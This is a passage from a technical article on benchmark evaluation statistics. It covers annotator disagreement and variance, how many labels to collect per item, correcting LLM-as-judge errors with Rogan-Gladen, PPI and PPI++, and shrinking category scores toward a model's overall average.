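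Alpha can also be low because nearly all the responses in a category get the same label. Suppose two annotators judge 60 responses about weapons. Both say "harmful" on 56, both say "safe" on one, and they split on three. They agree 95% of the time, but alpha is only 0.38, because two people who say "harmful" that often would agree about 92% of the time by chance. If 60 responses about cooking have the opposite pattern, with 56 "safe", one "harmful" and three splits, their alpha is also 0.38, but alpha for the two categories together is 0.90. The combined figure is high mostly because the annotators label most weapons responses "harmful" and most cooking responses "safe". A breakdown should therefore give both raw agreement and alpha for every category.

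Which group of annotators agrees most can depend on how agreement is measured. In the chatbot study, Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine annotators agreed with one another the most by a standard reliability measure, while White annotators agreed the most by the share who chose the most popular answer.

### Annotators as a source of error

If the target is the opinion of a population, the annotators are a sample from it, just as the items are a sample of possible items. Suppose that $N$ items each get labels from the same $K$ people, and the score is the average label. Its variance has three parts:

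$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{NK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}}{K}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ measures how much items differ in the share of people who would call them harmful. $\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}$ measures how much people differ in general strictness, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ covers everything else that makes two people label the same item differently. Adding items doesn't reduce the annotator term, because a strict annotator is strict on every item.

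If different people label each item, the strictness averages out over many more of them, and the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}}{NK}.$$

In the harassment category, half the labels are "harmful", so the total variance of a label is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With two possible labels, alpha is roughly $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ divided by that total, so $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is about 0.085. If the rates at which annotators choose "harmful" have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, $\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}$ is about 0.02, which leaves about 0.145 for $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$.

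| Design | Standard error of the category score |
|---|---|
| 60 items, the same 2 annotators throughout | 11.2 points |
| 600 items, the same 2 annotators throughout | 10.1 points |
| 60 items, the same 10 annotators throughout | 6.0 points |
| 60 items, 2 different annotators on each | 5.3 points |
| 60 items, 10 different annotators on each | 4.1 points |

Labeling ten times as many items barely reduces the error if the same two people label them all. Dividing the same number of labels among more people cuts the error by half. In the top row, the usual standard error, calculated from the 60 item averages, would be misleadingly small, at about 5 points, because it leaves out differences in the annotators' strictness.

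An evaluator can include that part of the error by using a bootstrap that resamples annotators as well as items, though this won't work well with only two or three annotators. If strictness varied by the same amount among the 104 people whose work Aroyo and colleagues kept, it would add only 1.4 points of error. It would add 3.9 points for the 13 multiracial annotators alone, so estimating a particular group's view requires a decent number of annotators from that group.

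Comparing two models removes some of this error if the same people judge both, because a strict annotator marks both down and the strictness mostly cancels. But annotators also differ in how much they prefer one model to the other. If the gap between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across annotators, this variation alone gives the average gap a standard error of about 7 points with two annotators and 3 with ten, however many items they label.

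### Why one label per item can be enough

An evaluator with money for 180 labels could buy one label for each of 180 items or three for each of 60. Many benchmark builders choose the second option and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that this is usually a waste if the goal is to find the better of two binary classifiers (models that choose between two labels).

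In their setup, the correct label is the one that most annotators in the whole population would choose. Each item receives an odd number $m$ of labels, a majority vote settles its test label, and the classifier with the higher score wins. The theorem says that for a large enough budget, $m = 1$ gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. It needs several assumptions:

- The items and the annotators for each item are independent random draws, so no small team labels everything.
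- A random annotator is more likely than not to give the correct label.
- Labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right.
- Uneven difficulty doesn't weaken the majority vote much more on the worse classifier's winning items than on the better one's.
- Unlabeled items cost nothing.

The basic idea is a race between signal and noise. If each label is correct with probability $q$, both sensitivity and specificity are $q$, so $J$ is $2q - 1$ and the observed gap is $J$ times the true gap. A vote of three raises $J$ by a factor of

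$$\frac{J_3}{J_1} = 1 + 2q(1-q),$$

which is never more than 1.5. Three times as many items shrink the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, so the extra items win.

That argument isn't quite a proof, because it compares upper bounds on the chance of error and one bound could be looser than the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a rare event shrinks as a sample grows. Let $x$ be the probability that an item favors the better classifier, $y$ the probability that it favors the worse one, and $z$ the probability that it favors neither. In the long run, each extra item multiplies the chance of failing to pick the better classifier by

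$$2\sqrt{xy} + z.$$

The proof must show that $m$ single-label items reduce this chance more than one item with $m$ votes. When $q$ is one half, voting adds nothing, so single labels do better because they cover more items. Dorner and Hardt show that the advantage of single labels grows as $q$ rises, and they extend the result to cases where the same items are hard for both classifiers and annotators.

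Suppose two classifiers have true accuracies of 80% and 70%, annotators are right 75% of the time, and errors are independent. An item with a single label favors the better classifier with probability 0.215 and the worse one with probability 0.165. Adding three such items multiplies the chance of failing to pick the better classifier by 0.990, while adding one item labeled by majority vote of three annotators multiplies it by 0.994. With 180 labels, the chances of picking the better classifier, counting a tie as a failure, are as follows:

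| Items | Labels on each | Chance that the better classifier scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 | 85% |
| 60 | 3 | 78% |
| 36 | 5 | 74% |

The theorem covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and a single label per item was consistently best. Human ratings of documents also give some support. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), studies with one rating per item produced more stable rankings than studies with two ratings per item on half as many documents.

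The theorem compares more labels with fewer labels *from the same annotators*, so it doesn't rule out paying for better annotators. In the example, 60 items with perfect labels would give an 88% chance of success, so a flawless expert would be worth three times the price of an ordinary annotator.

Its assumption about cost also matters a lot for small categories, where good items are often hard to write. In the same example, collecting three labels per item on fewer items is better once a new item costs more than about 1.2 labels. If annotators are right 90% of the time, that threshold rises to about four labels.

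The four comments that C and D labeled violate the assumption about label accuracy. C is the better model by majority vote, but it wins on comments where only 55% of people choose the majority label, while D wins on one where 95% do. With one label per comment, the comparison would favor D no matter how many similar comments the evaluator added. This result is wrong if the goal is to match the majority label most often, but correct if the goal is to agree with the largest share of people. Two strong models may well differ mainly on comments that divide people almost evenly, so an evaluator should collect several labels per comment on a pilot sample before relying on the theorem.

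### When the range of opinion is the target

Other research judges models by how closely they match the full distribution of human responses to each item. In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 items with five human responses each. Model A followed the human distribution exactly, and model B deviated from it by a controlled amount. They tested which of six resampling methods and eight scoring metrics gave the most accurate p-values. With the smallest deviation, the p-value from a method that used just one response per item was off by 0.063 even with its best metric, more than the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. The p-value from a method that used all five responses was off by 0.002. This result shows that evaluators should use all the labels they have, but it doesn't show how many to collect, because the study didn't vary the number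 of items or annotators.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied the trade-off between more items and more ratings per item, using simulations based on real datasets of offensive and toxic comments. When they measured the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, they needed at least 25 ratings per item for a significant result, even with 1,000 items. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human mean, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. They treated every rating as coming from a different person, so their simulations leave out the error that arises when a small team labels every item.

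Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They fitted simulations to five sets of human labels, varying the total from 100 to 50,000 labels and the number of labels per item from 1 to 500. Model B was a copy of model A with random noise mixed into its answers. The table shows the smallest total that produced a significant difference when noise made up 30% of the mixture, and how best to divide those labels among items. "Accuracy" compares majority votes, and "distribution" measures how far a model's spread of answers is from people's.

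| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Labels per item | Distribution: total labels | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

The accuracy results agree with Dorner and Hardt. The distribution results seem to call for panels so large that the budget covers only six to eight items. That is enough in the simulation because model A is perfect and model B is worse on every item. When two real models are compared, each does better on some items, and eight comments could never represent a category. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and didn't validate the designs on newly collected data.

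Their other results make the case for large panels look weaker still. Four of the five datasets had the narrowest confidence intervals for the distribution measure with only five to eight labels per item. The paper also reports how often A scored better than B with 2,500 labels on toxic comments (ties don't count):

| Labels per item | Items | A wins on accuracy | A wins on distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
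| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Even by the distribution measure, one label per item picked the better model about as often as 250 did.

Large panels help measure the size of the distance between human labels and a model's answers. Suppose people and a model are both evenly split on an item, so the true distance is zero. With five human labels and five model answers, the two samples will still differ by about 25 percentage points on average, by chance. With 100 of each, the difference falls to about 6 points. A small panel therefore makes every model look worse than it is and can hide the differences between good ones.

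A different score avoids most of this problem for models that give a probability. Let $s$ be the share of people who would call an item toxic, $r$ the model's estimate of that share, and $y$ one random person's label (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic). The average squared error is

$$\operatorname{E}[(y-r)^2] = s(1-s) + (s-r)^2.$$

The term $s(1-s)$ depends only on the item, so it cancels when we compare two models on the same items. The difference in their expected errors then depends only on how far each model's prediction is from the true share. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, a model that predicts 60% has an expected error of 0.24 and a model that predicts 80% has 0.28. With many items, one label per item is enough to estimate the average difference, even though a single label gives almost no information about the spread of opinion on its item.

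### Choosing between more items and more annotators

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research post, recommends more items if the goal is to match the majority, and more annotators per item, often over ten, if the goal is to capture the range of opinion. This is a reasonable starting point, but the right choice also depends on which score is used, what items cost and who does the labeling.

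When items are cheap and many different people do the labeling, the best way to compare two models by agreement with random annotators or by squared error is to collect more items with one label each. The same is true for agreement with the majority label if Dorner and Hardt's assumptions hold. More labels per item are worth paying for if the evaluator wants to know which items are contested, or how far a model's answers are from the full range of opinion on each item. If the same few people label everything, recruiting more people matters most, even if the total number of labels stays the same.

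If each new item costs as much as $c$ labels and different people label each one, the variance formula gives the best number of labels per item for an average score:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{annotator}})}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}$$

With the harassment figures, if an item costs as much as ten labels, the formula gives about four labels per item. If items are free, it gives zero, which in practice means one label per item. An evaluator who can't get more than 60 items can still reduce the standard error by adding annotators, but never below 3.8 points.

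Modeling each annotator's reliability when combining labels can also make rankings more stable. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compares methods that do this with majority voting. The gains in stability were largest on datasets with high disagreement, and on one with moderate disagreement every method was already perfectly stable. When labels are subjective, these methods can wrongly score annotators who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable and give their labels less weight.

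Evaluators should also publish every annotator's label, as Dorner and Hardt recommend where privacy allows. Readers can then rescore the models against a different target, which they can't do with only majority votes.

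## Using language models as judges

Human graders of free-form responses are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential early study, describes two main ways for an LLM judge to replace them. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer at a time. For a benchmark with right and wrong answers, the judge usually accepts or rejects each response, and evaluators often report the share it accepts as the tested model's accuracy.

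If a judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for every response, its errors would shrink all gaps by the same factor, $J$, and leave the models in the same order. But a judge can be much better at grading some subjects and models than others.

### How a judge's errors vary

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this on four MMLU-Pro subjects. The judge received a question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Since MMLU-Pro has an answer key, Fiedler could check every verdict. The table shows how one judge, Mistral Large, graded one model, Gemma 3 12B.

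| Subject | True accuracy | Share the judge accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 73.8% | 77.6% | 0.40 |
| Biology | 76.6% | 69.9% | 0.09 |
| Engineering | 39.3% | 47.6% | 0.34 |
| Law | 33.4% | 72.3% | 0.14 |

Gemma 3 is 43 points worse at law than at biology, but Mistral Large, acting as the judge, rated it slightly better at law. Mistral Large accepted about 72% of Gemma 3's wrong answers in law, perhaps because it couldn't follow the legal reasoning well enough to find the flaws.

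LLM judges can agree well with human raters overall and still make errors of this kind. Arawjo describes 860 student responses on four discussion topics, which six LLM judges scored for writing quality. The judges' average score agreed well with two human raters on a random sample (a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally "substantial agreement"). But the judges had graded some topics more harshly than others, so their scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores did not (p = 0.47).

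Language model judges can also miss more of an AI agent's successes when the record of its actions is long. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long records probably come from harder tasks, but an agent that takes more steps to succeed could still get less credit.

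Judges also treat models differently because they share more mistakes with some models than with others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A judge that relies on its own answer will accept a response that repeats its mistake. If such a judge were wrong on 40% of the questions that a model gets wrong, and their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, its specificity for that model would be 76%. The wrong answers of two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time, which would lower the specificity to 61%.

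When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. Giving the judge a reliable reference answer should reduce this problem. The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, underrated Gemma 3 in biology by about 10 points, even though both models come from the same developer.

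### Correcting a score with sensitivity and specificity

To correct a judge's errors, evaluators need a calibration set, a sample of responses that both humans and the judge have graded. Suppose model A answers the 60 items of the invented law category in free text. Humans grade a random 20 of its responses, and the judge grades all 60. The results for the 20 are as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
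|---|---|---|---|
| Human says correct | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Human says incorrect | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The judge's sensitivity is 12/15 and its specificity is 4/5, both 80%, so $J$ is 0.6. The judge accepts 28 of the other 40 responses, or 70%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. It solves the equation that relates observed to true accuracy. If the judge accepts a share $\hat{q}$ of the responses, the estimated true accuracy is

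$$\hat{p}_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat{q} + \text{specificity} - 1}{J} = \frac{0.70 + 0.80 - 1}{0.60} = 83\%.$$

The estimate has three sources of error: the $n$ responses that only the judge graded, the $m_1$ correct responses that determine the sensitivity, and the $m_0$ incorrect ones that determine the specificity. Writing $s_1$ for sensitivity and $s_0$ for specificity, the standard error is approximately

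$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{n} + \frac{\hat{p}^2 s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\hat{p})^2 s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}}.$$

The factor $1/J$ magnifies all three errors. For small samples, Lee and colleagues use a version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, much as the Wilson interval does. For model A, it gives a 95% interval from 39% to 100%. The 20 human grades alone, with 15 correct, give a narrower Wilson interval, from 53% to 89%, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate here by ignoring the judge.

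The corrected interval is wide, but in Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels, such intervals covered the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost always missed it. They also worked out when the correction is more precise than human grading alone. Even with unlimited judged responses and equal sensitivity and specificity, $J$ has to be at least 0.71 for a model with 50% accuracy and 0.76 for one with 75%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

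### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It subtracts the judge's average from the human average on the calibration set, then adds the difference to the judge's average on the remaining responses. The humans accepted 75% of the 20 calibration responses and the judge accepted 65%, so the judge's rate was 10 points too low. Adding those 10 points to the judge's 70% acceptance rate on the other 40 responses gives an estimate of 80%.

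A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge. Let $\bar{h}$ be the human average on the calibration set and $\bar{g}$ the judge's average on the same responses. Then

$$\hat{p}_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{h} + \lambda(\hat{q} - \bar{g}).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the human average alone. With $m$ calibration labels, the value that gives the smallest variance is

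$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}\times\frac{p(1-p)\,J}{q(1-q)},$$

which shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse. For model A it is about 0.33. The judge accepted a slightly larger share of the 40 responses than of the 20, so the estimate is a little above the human average: 75% + 0.33 × (70% − 65%), or about 77%.

The next table shows how the 95% margin depends on $J$ for a model with a true accuracy of 75%. It assumes that a human and the judge both grade 20 responses, that the judge alone grades another 40, and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. The 20 human grades alone give a margin of 19 points.

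| $J$ | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±19 points | ±17 | ±13 |
| 0.8 | ±24 | ±20 | ±15 |
| 0.6 | ±38 | ±24 | ±17 |
| 0.4 | ±63 | ±28 | ±18 |
| 0.2 | ±132 | ±30 | ±19 |

At a $J$ of 0.2, the Rogan-Gladen estimate says nothing about the model's accuracy, while PPI++ falls back on the human grades. (These are large-sample formulas. With only about five incorrect responses to estimate specificity from, the Rogan-Gladen margins are probably too optimistic.)

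Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that Rogan-Gladen has a larger variance than PPI in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that no method using the same data can do better than well-tuned PPI++ for right-or-wrong verdicts. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, giving each method about 41 to 49 human-labeled comparisons. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Without a judge, the same human labels would give an interval at most about 26 points wide. The judges' $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which was too low for their verdicts to contribute much.

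To compare two models, an evaluator can apply PPI++ to the difference between their scores on each item. Humans must then grade both models' responses to the same items to keep the comparison paired. Arawjo adds that evaluators using any form of PPI must choose the responses for human grading at random and must not tune the judge's instructions on the calibration set, because that would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per model, and Arawjo's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

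### When two models share a calibration set

PPI++ is more precise, but Rogan-Gladen seems to save more human labeling. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the calibration and test responses have different shares of correct answers, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. An evaluator could therefore label one model's responses, estimate the judge's error rates, and use them for every later model without further labeling, whereas PPI needs labels for each model.

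Fiedler studied what happens when the error rates do differ. With shared calibration, the specificity cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected gap is just the judge's raw gap divided by $J$:

$$\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B = \frac{\hat{q}_A - \hat{q}_B}{J}$$

As long as $J$ is positive, this correction can't change which model is ahead. It enlarges the raw gap and its standard error by about the same factor, so a significant raw result usually stays significant. If the judge's verdicts put the wrong model ahead, the correction widens that model's lead.

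Fiedler first simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points, in two series of tests:

- In one, $J$ was always 0.05 higher for the better model, and its overall level varied. Shared Rogan-Gladen intervals covered the true gap too rarely even at moderate levels of $J$, and coverage worsened as $J$ fell.
- In the other, $J$ was 0.3 for the worse model and up to 0.3 higher for the better one. At the largest difference, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw verdicts.

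PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed near 95% coverage in the first series and was comparatively stable in the second.

Separate Rogan-Gladen calibration for each model removed much of the bias in the simulations, but its estimates were noisier than those of PPI++.

The MMLU-Pro experiment compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler used a random third of the questions in each subject for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's responses, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one. The table gives the judges' $J$ for each model.

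| Subject | Judge | $J$ for Gemma 3 | $J$ for Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.25 to 0.02 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.14 to 0.08 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.46 to −0.13 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.51 to −0.19 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate on the test questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of its lead:

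| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |

The shared correction put Qwen 33 points ahead, with an interval far from zero, when Qwen was actually behind. Gemma 4 31B produced the same kind of error, with a corrected gap of −21.8 points.

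Most of the trouble came from sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was low for both models, at 40% and 35%. If the error rates from Qwen (B) are applied to Gemma 3 (A), the bias in A's estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{p_A\,(\text{difference in sensitivity}) - (1-p_A)\,(\text{difference in specificity})}{J_B},$$

where each difference is A's rate minus B's. With Fiedler's figures this is about −46 points. The actual estimate for Gemma 3 was 24%, or 52 points below its true accuracy.

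Like Mistral Large, Gemma 4 31B accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct biology responses, which suggests that the responses themselves were unusual. The judges were supposed to accept only reasoning that was accurate and sufficient to reach the answer, so they would have been right to reject a correct guess with little explanation, although Fiedler's scoring counts such a rejection as an error. The low $J$ may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between what the judges assessed and what the answer key measures, but it affects the comparison in the same way whatever its cause.

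PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead but overstated the lead by about 10 points, and neither of its intervals contained the true value. For Gemma 3, the formula for $\lambda$ gives the judge a weight of only about 5%, so the estimate is almost entirely the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, which are a third of the total. Gemma 3 apparently did better on those questions (about 80%) than on the rest (77%), while Qwen did worse. Another random split could have given a much better result, so the experiment doesn't show that PPI++ generally exaggerates gaps when the judge is poor.

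In math, the true gap was 0.3 points, and neither judge's $J$ differed significantly between the models. The shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead, of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. PPI++ gave gaps of less than one point, with intervals that included zero. Sharing a correction between models can therefore mislead even when the difference in $J$ isn't significant, especially when the models are close.

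In law, Mistral Large overrated both models by 39 points. The errors were so similar that the raw gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6, but this was luck. In engineering the errors didn't cancel, and Gemma 3's true lead of 1.2 points became 9.3 in the raw verdicts and 20.8 after the shared correction.

Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. This is good advice for a large subject, but a small category has too few labels for precise estimates. With 20 labels per model and the error rates of the worked example, each estimate of $J$ has a standard error of about 0.21. The 95% interval for the difference would be ±0.57, so even a difference as large as the one in biology would usually go undetected.

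### The labels the judge was meant to save

Taken literally, these results imply that every combination of model and category needs its own calibration set. A new judge can grade the same calibration responses, so it doesn't need new human labels. With 20 categories of 60 items, Arawjo's recommended 30 labels per set would require 1,200 human grades for two models and 6,000 for ten, which is half of all the responses in each case.

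The benefit would also be small. Arawjo gives a formula for the effective number of human labels when humans grade $m$ of the $N$ responses in a category:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human grades. For a model with 75% accuracy and a judge with a $J$ of 0.8, $\rho^2$ is about 0.57, and combining the judge's verdicts with 30 human labels in a 60-item category gives an estimate as precise as 42 human labels would alone. With a $J$ of 0.6, the equivalent is 35 labels. In a category of 1,000 items, the same 30 labels and the better judge would be equivalent to 67. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. At 75% accuracy and with equal sensitivity and specificity, those limits correspond to a $J$ of about 0.69 and 0.50. None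 of Fiedler's 16 estimates of $J$, from two judges, two models and four subjects, reached 0.69, and only four reached 0.50.

For a category of 60 items and two models, the best option may be to have people grade all 120 responses. This avoids both judge error and the wider interval that comes from correcting for it. Evaluators who can't do this for every category could do it for the few that matter most to them and use a judge for the rest.

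Another compromise is to calibrate the judge in one category and use its error rates in others, which assumes that the judge grades them all equally well. In Fiedler's data, if Mistral Large's error rates for Gemma 3 in math are used to correct the other subjects, Gemma 3's estimated accuracy is 59% in law and 53% in biology, but its true accuracy is 33% and 77%. A shared correction can't change the order of two categories, just as it can't change the order of two models. Statistical methods that partly pool PPI estimates across categories make a weaker assumption but still need some labels in each category.

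A random audit requires much weaker assumptions about the judge. Ameur and colleagues have humans grade a random sample of the responses, each selected with a known probability. A statistical model predicts whether each response is correct from the judge's verdict and features such as task type and length. The method then adjusts the average prediction using the prediction errors in the sample, giving more weight to responses that were less likely to be selected. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the evaluator controls the sampling.

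They tested this on partly simulated data from four agents. A correction that assumed the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. The audit's average error was under 0.3 points for every agent. They also tried calibrating the judge separately in 48 cells, defined by task type, length and number of tool calls. Even with 4,800 labels, about a fifth of the agents' work fell in cells with fewer than five correct or fewer than five incorrect examples, and the typical error was 7.7 points. An audit of 12% of the responses had an error of about 2 points.

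That last figure is for an agent's overall success rate. In a category of 60 items, a 12% audit covers about seven responses, too few to give a precise score for each cell. A small random audit can therefore establish which model is better overall, but a claim about one category requires enough human grades in that category.

Using several judges requires no human labels, but it works well only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. Repeated verdicts from one judge are no substitute for verdicts from several. If a judge has a 60% chance of misgrading a response, the majority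 of three verdicts will misgrade it 65% of the time.

Some methods estimate each judge's reliability from agreement among the judges and give the more reliable ones more weight. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does this and produces better rankings than weighting all judges equally. But the method assumes that a judge's reliability is the same in every domain and that the judges' errors are independent. The first assumption makes it poorly suited to category-level comparisons, because a judge that is good at math may be nearly useless in biology.

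If part of a category has no calibration labels, an evaluator can report a range instead of a single score. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are much longer than any that humans have graded. The lower limit is the model's accuracy if all the long responses are wrong, and the upper limit is its accuracy if they are all right. In Ameur and colleagues' example, the range is 44.5% to 64.5%, before allowing for sampling error, and the true accuracy is 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates for short responses to the long ones gives 43.1%, which is outside the range. Calculating the range requires no assumption about how the judge treats long responses, but it can show that one model is more accurate than another only if their ranges don't overlap.

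## Combining information across categories

A direct estimate uses only a category's own items, and with 15 items its standard error is about 11 percentage points. But a model's other results also carry information about that category. If a model averages 75% over 20 subjects and its accuracy rarely differs much between them, a score of 9 out of 15 in one subject is probably partly bad luck. Shrinkage quantifies this by moving each category's estimate toward a value predicted from other data, and it moves noisier estimates further.

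### Weighting a score against a prediction

The shrunken estimate is a weighted average of the category's own score $z$ and a prediction $m$:

$$\hat\theta = \gamma z + (1-\gamma)\,m, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

Here $d$ is the sampling variance of the score (its standard error squared), and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true category accuracies around their predictions. If the sampling error and the distance between truth and prediction are unrelated, an estimate with weight $w$ on the score has an average squared error of

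$$w^2 d + (1-w)^2\sigma^2.$$

The squared error is smallest at $w = \gamma$, where it equals $\gamma d$. The direct estimate has a squared error of $d$, so shrinkage with this weight multiplies the squared error by $\gamma$.

The simplest version uses the model's average accuracy as the prediction for every category. Suppose the average is 75% and true category accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of 8 points. The model scores 60% in two categories, one with 15 items and one with 300.

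| | 15 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% (9 right) | 60% (180 right) |
| Standard error of the score | 11.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Weight on the score | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Shrunken estimate | 69.9% | 61.3% |
| Typical error of the shrunken estimate | 6.5 points | 2.4 points |

The small category's estimate moves two thirds of the way to the average, while the large one's hardly moves. In both cases, the prediction adds as much information as about 29 extra items ($0.75 \times 0.25/\sigma^2$). That triples the information in the small category but adds only a tenth to the large one. If the model's true accuracies varied by 15 points instead of 8, the prediction would add only as much as 8 items.

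Nobody knows $\sigma^2$ in advance, but the scores themselves contain an estimate of it. They vary both because the true values differ and because of sampling error, so subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the scores leaves roughly $\sigma^2$. (If the result is negative, the estimate is zero.)

The same method works for the gap between two models. In the invented benchmark, A's leads over B in 20 categories average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 9.9, and each has a standard error of 7.1. The estimated variance of the true leads is $9.9^2 - 7.1^2$, or about 48, and $\gamma$ is 0.49. A's lead in law shrinks from 15 points to about 10, with an interval from roughly 0 to 20. Its lead in cybersecurity, the largest of the 20, shrinks from 25 points to 15. If the assumed distribution of true leads is right, this shrinkage removes the exaggeration that comes from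 singling out the largest gap.

Model A also leads on average in the other categories, which is some evidence that it leads in law but no evidence that law is a specialty. Its shrunken lead in law is only 5 points above its average lead, give or take 10.

Twenty categories give only a rough estimate of $\sigma^2$. In this example, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of A's true leads runs from about 3 to 13 points. Across that interval, the weight ranges from 0.12 to 0.76 and the estimated lead in law from 6 to 13 points. A Bayesian analysis averages over the possible values of $\sigma^2$ instead of choosing one. With only five or six categories, the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about the spread beforehand.

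Perfect scores are also a problem here. Their estimated sampling variance is zero, so the weight on the score becomes 1 and the least reliable kind of estimate gets no shrinkage. Calculating $d$ from the model's average accuracy, as in the table, avoids this.

### Better predictions than the average

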